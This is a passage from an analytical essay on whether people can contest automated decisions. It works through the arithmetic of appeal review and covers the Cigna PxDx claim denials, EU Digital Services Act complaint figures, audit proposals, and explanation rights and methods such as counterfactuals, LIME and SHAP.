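|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 refusals, system right 97% | 3% | 30 | 25.5 | 145.5 | 150 |
| Appeals only, system right 97% | 27% | 30 | 15.3 | 7.3 | 22 |
| Appeals only, system right 99.5% | 6% | 5 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 9.9 |

With these reviewers and appeal rates, appeals stop reducing errors once the system is right about 98.6 per cent of the time. The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on who appeals. In the example, wrongly refused people are 12 times as likely to appeal as rightly refused people. If they were only three times as likely, say 15 per cent against 5, review would increase errors even with the 97 per cent system, from 30 to about 33. A confusing letter or an unanswered phone line could make review less accurate as well as less fair if it discourages people like Tully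 more than people with weak cases. For appeals to help with the 99.5 per cent system, wrongly refused people would have to be about 35 times as likely to appeal.

Checking everything also wears reviewers out. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

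The experiment on default judgments illustrates the rule. Among other things, the file had to prove when the debtor last paid and that the creditor sued within four years of that date. The file failed this test in 32 of 204 readings, so the error share was 16 per cent, and a clerk who passed every file unread would have made 32 errors. The published rates imply that the students without AI found 29 of the 32 bad files but wrongly failed about 42 good ones. They therefore made about 45 errors, a rate of 22 per cent. The students with the assistant found 31 bad files and wrongly failed about 23 good ones, for about 24 errors. The assistant had brought the error rate down to 12 per cent, below the error share. The correct answers came from majority votes among trained law students, so a few of the "errors" may have been correct.

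### Shared errors

The rule assumes that reviewers are as good at spotting the system's mistakes as they are at judging any other case. This often isn't true, because cases that are hard for the system tend to be hard for people too.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people without special expertise. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception, among other things. With one set excluded because it was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini got 68.9 per cent right, while the people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The majority was therefore right on roughly 29 per cent of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with about 60 per cent of those that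 the model got right.

The clinicians reading knee scans shared fewer errors with their AI. Without its help, they correctly read about 77 per cent of the scans it got wrong and 88 per cent of the others. If the care authority's reviewers corrected half of the wrong refusals on appeal instead of 85 per cent, but still overturned 15 per cent of the right ones, errors would fall only from 30 to about 28.

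People and the model sometimes make different errors. In the deception tests, people noticed attempts at social manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at technical threats. Human reviewers could therefore be valuable even with a poor overall score, if the authority knew which cases to send them.

### New evidence

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer sees the same file as the system. In Tully's case, the reviewer can also talk to her daughter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe the same difference in criminal courts. A risk score uses recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. A judge sees those too, and may also notice genuine remorse or a gang tattoo. But a judge can also be swayed by a defendant's manner or by tiredness.

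A review of the research found that judges often override risk scores, but it found little evidence on when this makes decisions better or worse. The scores had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These tools are also weak predictors. Studies rated pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. We can therefore learn little from judges' experience with them about overriding a system that is right 97 per cent of the time.

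New evidence matters a great deal because it lowers r, the reviewer's error rate. Suppose statements from relatives and therapists cut r from 15 to 3 per cent on appeals. Even with the 99.5 per cent system, review would then reduce errors from 5 to between 3 and 4. It may not help that much, because applicants only bring evidence in their favour, and reviewers may start to grant allowances to people who don't need them. Still, new evidence is the best reason to expect that a less capable reviewer can correct a more capable system.

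### Overriding only when confident

Most reviewers will let a decision stand if they have only a slight doubt about it. When there are two possible outcomes, their overrides reduce errors if more than half of them overturn wrong decisions. This rule holds even if the reviewer's errors are not independent of the system's.

The knee clinicians met this test easily. They reached the right diagnosis in about 67 per cent of the readings where the AI was wrong, and a wrong one in less than 1 per cent of those where it was right. Overall, they corrected roughly ten of its diagnoses for each one they changed from right to wrong. If the care authority's reviewers did as well, checking all 1,000 refusals by the 97 per cent system would cut the errors from 30 to 16 or 17. With the 99.5 per cent system, checking everything would still raise errors, from 5 to 8 or 9, but checking only appeals would reduce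 them to between 3 and 4. Reviewers of care applications would find it hard to match clinicians who were reading scans for one injury, with the AI's confidence displayed beside each diagnosis.

Showing people an AI's confidence does not always help them much. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed with AI teammates. The players gave an answer, saw two AI suggestions with confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. These teams did better than either people or AI alone. But when the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was almost useless for telling who was right. The question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, so the teams' success may not carry over to ordinary work.

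Xu and colleagues used confidence to decide whether to take the person's answer or the model's. The best method improved on the model alone by 0.4 percentage points, too little for a study of that size to distinguish from chance. They also showed people the model's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

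Reviewers' own confidence can mislead them too. When one of the AI teammates agreed with the quiz players' wrong first answer, the players failed to switch to the correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. A reviewer who already suspects that Tully is exaggerating might be just as unlikely to change their mind if the system's score supports that suspicion. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which covers two studies of people making judgements with an AI's output in front of them, concludes that it is difficult to help such people meaningfully when the AI is usually right.

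An operator that tests its reviewers with planted errors should include some correct decisions in the test too. A reviewer who catches every planted error may also be overturning many sound decisions, and a test made up only of errors would not show this.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

A wrong refusal and a wrong grant are seldom equally bad, but counting errors gives them the same weight. If Tully is wrongly refused the allowance, she may fall while dressing alone, whereas if someone else wrongly gets it, the authority pays for an aide that person could manage without.

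When reviewers override the 99.5 per cent system every time they disagree with it, appeals correct about 2.6 wrong refusals and create about 7.5 wrong grants. Appeals still reduce harm if a wrong refusal is at least three times as bad as a wrong grant. Many people would say it is, at least until the budget runs out. After that, each wrong grant may take an allowance away from someone like Tully, and the two mistakes become much closer in seriousness.

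When students without AI checked default judgment files for the requirement about the last payment, they made more errors than a clerk who passed every file would have. But most of their errors were good files wrongly failed, which only delayed a creditor. The clerk would have passed all 32 bad files, and a default judgment can lead to a debtor losing part of their wages. The students' review did less harm overall if wrongly passing a bad file is at least one and a half times as bad as wrongly failing a good one.

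Review can also be harder to justify when wrongly overriding a decision does more harm than wrongly upholding it. If a system suspends the accounts of suspected fraudsters, a wrong override may let a thief back in, and the victims have no part in the appeal. People appeal refusals but not grants, so appeals don't correct the system's wrong grants.

As the system improves, a wrong refusal has to do more harm relative to a wrong grant for review to be worthwhile. If the care authority's system were right 99.9 per cent of the time, with the same reviewers and appeal rates, a wrong refusal would have to be about 15 times as bad as a wrong grant.

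## Can review keep up with fast decisions made in millions?

A reviewer who can spot errors still needs time to look for them. Suppose an operator makes a million decisions a day and a person spends three minutes checking each one. That is 50,000 hours of work a day, or 6,250 people working eight hours each. If the operator reviews only the 1 per cent of decisions that people appeal, at thirty minutes each, it needs 625 people.

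The saving depends on few people appealing. At an appeal rate of 10 per cent, the operator would need 6,250 reviewers again, and software that drafts appeals could raise the rate quickly. An operator with too few reviewers also builds up a backlog. If 500 reviewers each handle 16 appeals a day, they clear 8,000 of the 10,000 that arrive. After 100 working days the backlog is 200,000, and a new appeal waits 25 working days for review.

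### Harm that comes before the appeal

When a system stops a care allowance overnight, a successful appeal can repay the money later but cannot supply the help the person missed. Each of the three usual remedies puts a burden on someone.

One option is to suspend the decision once the person appeals. Courts already do this for companies. In the *Order on Motion to Stay Judgment* (2026), a US federal court suspended a judgment against the insurer Cigna Health and Life until its appeals are over, and approved a bond of $150,000. Such a bond protects the side that won the judgment if the appeal fails, so the party that gains from the delay covers the risk. Tully could not afford a bond, so the care authority would have to carry the risk.

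Another remedy is to delay every decision for a fixed period, whether or not anyone appeals. This protects people who are slow to object, but it is expensive. Suppose the authority stops 1,000 allowances of €250 a week, 30 of them wrongly. A two-week delay costs €485,000 in payments to the 970 people who no longer qualify, or about €16,000 for each person wrongly cut off. Suspending only the decisions that people appeal costs much less if they appeal at the rates assumed earlier, 60 per cent of those wrongly cut off and 5 per cent of the rest. A four-week review costs about €48,500 in undue payments and protects 18 of the 30 people wrongly cut off, at about €2,700 each.

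Those rates would probably not hold, because payment during an appeal gives everyone a reason to appeal. If all 1,000 did, the undue payments would reach €970,000. The share of wrong decisions among the appeals would also be as low as in the earlier calculation, where reviewers added more errors than they removed. The authority could claim the money back from people who lose, but that would deter some people with good cases from appealing.

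Suspending a refusal does not help a new applicant, who has no allowance to keep. Tully would need the third remedy, a provisional payment until the review ends. It has the same drawbacks as suspension, and the authority also has to start a service that it may soon withdraw.

Delaying a decision is a poor remedy when waiting does more harm than acting. A platform that leaves a suspected fraudster's account open for two weeks exposes other customers to possible fraud, and a violent video may reach most of its audience in a day. In such cases the operator has to act first, and the person affected depends on a fast review afterward.

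In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that courts rule slowly and after the fact, while AI agents act at machine speed. They propose software that checks each act against the applicable legal rules before it goes ahead. This could stop a system from cutting an allowance without legal authority or before a notice period ends, but it would not detect that an assessor had ticked the wrong box.

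### The Cigna refusals

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied claims in bulk. A system called PXDX compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it. According to former employees, company doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, which is more than 40 doctors working full time for those two months.

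Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reported that the company also said PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx relied on a list of procedures and diagnoses, which is certainly not more capable than doctors, so the problem was the volume of claims and the cost of dealing with them.

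Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered refusing claims for a nerve test. It expected to turn down more than 17,800 a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more than that. If the law had effectively required one, Cigna would have had good reason to keep paying for the test rather than hire more doctors.

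Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Patients who later sued put the figure at roughly 0.2 per cent, according to InsuranceNewsNet. For 300,000 refusals, that would mean 15,000 appeals by Cigna's estimate and 600 by the patients'. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for the blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Cigna's first reviewer upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test.

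Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims that depended on PxDx for three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on them and they had none to the contrary. A patient who doesn't know which process refused an insurance claim can hardly contest that process.

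For the others, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. He wrote that this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition could go forward.

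At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and no court has yet ruled on whether they are. Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed timetable, arguments over whether the two may represent other patients would run until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals that ProPublica counted.

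### Complaints to online platforms

Online platforms decide far more cases than insurers do. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and automated systems took down 94.1 per cent of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026). TikTok's moderation staff for the region had shrunk from 6,354 to 3,738 since October 2024.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows this kind of automation for the first decision but restricts it for complaints. Article 20 lets users complain to the platform for free, and the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. Users who lose can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. Article 20 doesn't limit how many complaints one employee may supervise, so a platform could decide them in batches much like Cigna's while claiming to comply.

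Many complaints succeed. Since the Digital Services Act began to apply, users have appealed 165 million decisions and platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The largest platforms now have to publish figures in a common format twice a year. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up their reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed the outcome.

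| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |

These figures are not error rates for all decisions, because people who think a platform wronged them are more likely to complain. They also don't show which platforms are more accurate. A seller who sends in a missing document may win a reversal even if the removal was correct at the time, and YouTube's low figure could reflect good first decisions, weak complaints or reviewers reluctant to overturn decisions.

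An operator's reported accuracy can also seem inconsistent with the number of decisions it reverses. Global Dating Insights reported that TikTok made some 112 million removals in the same half-year, 93.8 per cent of them without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of these automated decisions. That implies about 2.5 million mistakes, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because users can also complain about account bans and other restrictions. But anyone who relied on the 97.6 per cent would badly underestimate how often TikTok reversed its decisions.

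Human review of every complaint looks feasible at this volume. TikTok's roughly 3,700 EU moderators could have spent about 14 minutes on each of the 15.4 million complaints if they had done no other work. Spending three minutes on each of the 112 million removals would have taken about 5,600 people.

Very few users take their complaints to an out-of-court dispute body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided, and the platforms lost 85.5 per cent of those that reached a decision. The largest platforms face a growing number of disputes. Davies (2026) reported that one dispute body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, about one every 22 minutes. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of cases where it could see the content. In disputes over suspended accounts, platforms mostly did not supply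 any content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

Platforms can also reduce reviewers' work by making complaints harder or riskier to file. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process does not let users explain their case or attach evidence. Meta disputes this. If the Commission is right, Meta's process excludes the new facts that help a weaker reviewer most. The DSA also lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. YouTube accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions that Maynard found. Some of these probably stopped spam, but a good complaint that YouTube's reviewers wrongly reject also counts towards suspending the person who filed it.

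### Random samples and group decisions

An operator that makes a million decisions a day can estimate its error rate by reviewing 1,000 of them, chosen at random. At thirty minutes each, that takes about 63 reviewers. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, the estimate will usually fall within about one percentage point of it. But reviewing the sample would correct only about 30 of that day's 30,000 errors, so almost nobody affected by an error would get a remedy.

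The reviewers of a sample must also be very accurate. If they err in 15 per cent of cases, they will disagree with the system about 17 per cent of the time, even if the system is wrong in only 3 per cent. And a random sample is likely to miss faults that affect few people. In a sample of 1,000 cases a day, a condition that occurs in one case in 10,000 would turn up about once in ten days, so the operator should deliberately sample more unusual cases.

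A single decision can correct a fault that affects many people. The Cigna plaintiffs argue in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna used one process to deny thousands of claims in bulk. Judge Drozd let them seek both payment of their own claims and an order changing the process, because paying one patient leaves the process in place for the next patient.

Courts will not group cases that differ too much. Becker's *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment* reports that a judge in another suit refused to treat Cigna's customers as a class because its conduct might have been lawful towards some and unlawful towards others. Correcting everyone's case can also hurt some people. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Reaches Class Settlement Over Provider List Coding Error* (2025) describes a settlement for about 1,460 people, which the family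 who sued valued at more than $5.7 million. More than $4.6 million of that was for Cigna's agreement not to reprocess the affected claims. Reprocessing them could have brought patients new bills.

In Tully's case, a group decision could require the authority to recheck every form on which an assessor ticked "washes and dresses without help" but didn't ask who else was in the house. Somebody would still have to look at Tully's own file to take account of her daughter's move in the spring.

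### An AI system as the first reviewer

A second AI system could read every appeal on the day it arrives. Suppose it grants the 30 per cent that it finds clearly justified and passes the rest to people. The operator with 10,000 appeals a day then needs about 440 reviewers instead of 625. If the system may also reject 60 per cent and pass on only the hardest 10 per cent, the operator needs about 63 reviewers, but 6,000 people a day lose their appeals without a human reading them.

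The DSA rules out that second design for platform complaints. Where Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to human intervention, an automated rejection cannot satisfy that right either. The first design is easier to defend, but the DSA's wording also covers successful complaints, so staff would still have to supervise decisions to grant them.

The second system adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first. Given the same form, with the same ticked box, a similar model will probably also arrive at about 41 points. The second system becomes useful when it receives new evidence, such as a statement from Tully's daughter, and detects that the evidence contradicts the form. The operator also chooses how readily the system grants appeals, and saves money when the system grants few. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the system's rejections, and someone outside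 the operator should see the results.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, defends AI overseers by arguing that the alternative is often no review at all. American agencies make millions of decisions a year, and most get no outside review. An AI overseer could examine all of them and send the doubtful ones to people. This is a good argument for adding AI checks to decisions that nobody reviews now, but a weaker one for replacing human reviewers.

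### Auditing the whole system

Caputo's larger proposal is to move much of the scrutiny from single decisions to the system that makes them. It starts from what Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap, in which governments need expertise for complex problems, but the more expert they become, the less the courts, the legislature and the public can understand and control them. Since 1887, American law has responded by requiring records, reasons and disclosure, which let a judge check how an agency decided without redoing its science. These requirements have piled up, and revising one number in an air quality standard took three years and involved 700,000 public comments.

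Caputo thinks AI could help review keep up if checking a system takes fewer resources than running it, and proposes three legal changes for US agencies. The first would require an agency to add a "Model and System Dossier" to its official record. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, monitoring, and every change to it. It would also state whether human reviewers have discretion and whether they use it.

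The second change covers model updates, because retraining a model may in effect change the rule an agency applies even when the rule's text stays the same. If the care authority were an American agency and a new version of its model raised the refusal rate from 30 to 36 per cent, the authority would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effect. The same would apply if the new version relied on different factors, treated some group differently or had a different basic design. Minor adjustments would need only a log entry.

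The third is "deference to audit". Judges would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation. Because the agency's own auditors might share its blind spots, Caputo also wants government auditors from outside the agency and a central body for high-impact systems. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

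The great advantage of an audit over reading files is that it can serve a million decisions as well as a thousand. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing grows in step with the complexity of the systems. The proposal also does little about Cigna or TikTok, because it concerns how courts review government agencies. When an audited system turns out to be unlawful, past decisions are hard to correct, because cancelling them all could leave millions of people waiting. Caputo would therefore often have courts send the matter back to the agency while the decisions stand, unless the system had systematically denied benefits to people entitled to them.

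Tully could object that even if the audit confirmed the system was right 97 per cent of the time, she would have no aide. At 99.5 per cent accuracy, an operator making a million decisions a day would still wrong 5,000 people, and the high average does not correct any of their cases.

A defender of audit can reply that case-by-case review also wrongs people once reviewers add more errors than they remove, and that those people matter as much as Tully does. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants officials to recheck every refusal from the same form. It doesn't justify closing the appeal route, which Caputo doesn't propose. Caputo wants agencies to give people individual explanations and help with appeals, and the deference would cover only the technical part of a decision. Whether Tully washes and dresses alone is a question of fact that no audit of the model can settle.

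She would be much worse off if she accepted the facts and disputed the 41 points. A court would presume that the estimate was reasonable unless she could point to a flaw in the system, and her single case could not prove one. The dossier might help her if its error rates showed that the system underestimates the needs of people who live alone. Otherwise she would lose, and nobody would have considered whether 41 was the right score for her.

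## Do explanations show a person that a decision was wrong?

To identify a flaw in the system, Tully would have to learn something about how it arrived at 41 points. EU law gives people a right to an explanation, and computer scientists have developed several methods of producing one. How much an explanation helps depends largely on what the person thinks went wrong.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

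An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a protected trade secret. It had told her, for example, that certain socio-demographic data about her had carried equal weight.

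In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company, because CK could not tell from this how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying that the company had done enough. CK then sued, and the Vienna court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The assessment that cost her the contract had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month, so the explanation she received seemed to be of a different result.

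An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK would need to check the company's account. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR entitled her to.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The operator must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, because people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the operator must still explain a complex process.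 The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the company's two credit assessments of the claimant differed, the company would also have to explain why.

An operator that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. Case-by-case review is a reasonable compromise, since a judge can check the company's explanation against its formula without publishing the formula. But CK may never see the formula, and the judge who checks it does not know CK's circumstances.

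### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human took part. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the act, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Tully would therefore need Article 86 mainly if an official had really weighed her file, because the refusal would then fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

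The date from which Article 86 applies has become less clear. A consumer manual from the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the act became generally applicable that day, but the Omnibus postponed the main rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so it has probably applied since August 2026. However, the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, so an operator could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that Article 86 doesn't cover any system yet. In *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises operators to check the date of each obligation separately rather than assume a blanket postponement.

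BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun and Bradstreet standard should apply to Article 86. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants explanations that let people recognise a breach of the law, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. It warns that without official guidelines the right could become purely formal. Even an explanation that met BEUC's standard might not help Tully, because a system can comply with every rule and still underestimate her need.

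### Counterfactuals, LIME and SHAP

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70 per cent. Its model uses only monthly income and existing debt. An applicant earns €2,400 a month and owes €9,000. The model predicts a 64 per cent chance that she will repay, so the lender refuses her application.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have flipped the result. For a rejected loan application, software tries altered versions and keeps the approved one closest to the original. The applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with €1,500 less debt, though €300 more income might also have been enough. Which of these is "closest" depends on how the software compares debt with income, and the operator usually decides that.

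LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each feature matters for applicants similar to her. It runs many slightly altered copies of her application through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula might show that each extra €1,000 of debt lowers the predicted chance by 4 points and each extra €100 of income raises it by 2.

SHAP, or Shapley Additive Explanations, divides the difference between her result and the average among the factors behind it, using a method from game theory for sharing out a group's winnings. If the average predicted chance is 75 per cent, hers is 11 points lower. Suppose the prediction would be 60 per cent from her debt alone and 73 per cent from her income alone. Adding debt first and then income gives −15 for debt and +4 for income. Adding income first gives −2 for income and −9 for debt. SHAP averages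 the two orders, so debt gets −12 and income +1. Her below-average income can count slightly in her favour if people with that much debt usually earn even less.

All three methods can explain why the model produced 64 per cent, but none tests whether that figure is right. If her real chance of repaying were 80 per cent, the explanations would be the same.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues prove this observation. They count a refusal as contestable if the applicant would in fact have repaid, or if her true probability of repaying, given correct data, was above the lender's threshold. They set aside objections to the lender's principles, such as the complaint that the threshold is too strict.

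An explanation can seem to expose an error when it conflicts with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 800 German credit records. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved them for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more improved this applicant's prediction. The applicant would seem to have a winning argument, since someone fit to borrow the larger sum should be fit to borrow the smaller one.

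But the contradiction shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it might be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues construct an artificial model to prove this can happen. The model approves people when it estimates their chance of repaying the loan at above 50 per cent, but it overestimates everyone whose real chance is low. It gives someone with a 20 per cent chance an estimate of 40 per cent and refuses them, while it gives someone with a 26 per cent chance an estimate of 52 per cent and approves them. The first person can truthfully complain that a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan, but the refusal was still correct.

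A conflict with a LIME explanation is weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. The same artificial model estimates an 80 per cent chance for someone whose real chance is 60 per cent, and its estimates fall from there as the real chance rises. LIME would correctly show that this trend runs the wrong way, but the model is still right to approve this person and everyone similar. The paper discusses SHAP only in a footnote on one variant, which it describes as even less useful because that variant relies heavily on predictions for people quite unlike the applicant.

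The credit model in the example was deliberately crude. It was right 68 per cent of the time, and approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Applicants to a competent lender would probably see such glaring contradictions less often. When they do, the decision in their own case is somewhat more likely to have been wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues accept such a contradiction as a starting point for a challenge but consider it a very weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere.

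### What would justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues instead propose three kinds of evidence: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong data, and decisive facts that the system never had. Only the first bears directly on the model's judgment. A lender makes many arbitrary choices when it trains a model, such as which random numbers to start from, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people.

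Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Then 70 are wrong if she ought to be approved and 30 are wrong if she ought to be refused, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people this figure.

The figure identifies cases in which the result depended on luck. That seems a good reason for a human to look at the case again, and perhaps to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, but it does not show an error. The figure does not mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct answer, the lender happened to use one of the 70 models that got it right. Even a unanimous refusal would not prove much, since models trained on the same records can share a mistake.

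When the data is wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people run the model on corrected values. If Tully could untick "washes and dresses without help" and the score rose to 55, the authority would have to reverse its decision or question its own model. Neither she nor the reviewer would need to understand how the model works or judge its reasoning.

New facts are harder to handle. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more errors on average than an ideal model with less. But a lender rarely has any model, let alone an ideal one, that accounts for the particular fact an applicant brings. The outcome therefore depends again on the reviewer's judgment of how much that fact matters, though the reviewer now knows something the system did not.

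### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for grounds to overturn the decision. Counterfactuals are sometimes useful for triggering a review, especially in challenges to discrimination.

Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after an algorithm took account of his personality test results. The counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test score was necessary to his case but not sufficient. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the score and did not affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show that it did not affect his work, but another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such reports. A counterfactual such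 as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own.

This is consistent with the proof by Freiesleben and colleagues, who leave ethical objections aside. A counterfactual is evidence about the model, so it can support a complaint that the model relied on something it should have ignored, even if the prediction was accurate. To support a complaint that the prediction was wrong, the person also needs evidence about the world.

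Sometimes the person has evidence that the decision was wrong. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he is told that it would not have done so if he ate meat or other animal products. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern generally makes sense. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Even if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has a specific reason to think that his case is among the other 5 per cent. He could tell from the counterfactual which part of his medical history was relevant, but only because he knew about diet, iron, anaemia and thalassaemia.

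Counterfactuals are a poor way to find data errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but one about her savings would not. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

They also worry about who chooses the counterfactual. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and an operator can pick those that give the person nothing to object to, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. An employer may truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a doctorate would have changed the result, but not mention that being a white man would have changed it too. Checking race and sex separately could miss this, because the result might change only when both do. With ten protected features, each with one alternative value,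 there are 1,023 combinations to check. The Court of Justice has suggested that an operator might satisfy the GDPR by telling people how different data would have changed the result, which seems to leave much of this choice to the operator.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Some people would also use the answers to game the system, and case workers cost money. Huang and Grote acknowledge these problems and leave open how much cost is acceptable. Their proposal would help Behm and the mortgage applicant more than it would help Tully dispute the estimate, because a case worker cannot suggest a useful question without some idea of where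 the model goes wrong.

### Explaining a system that judges better

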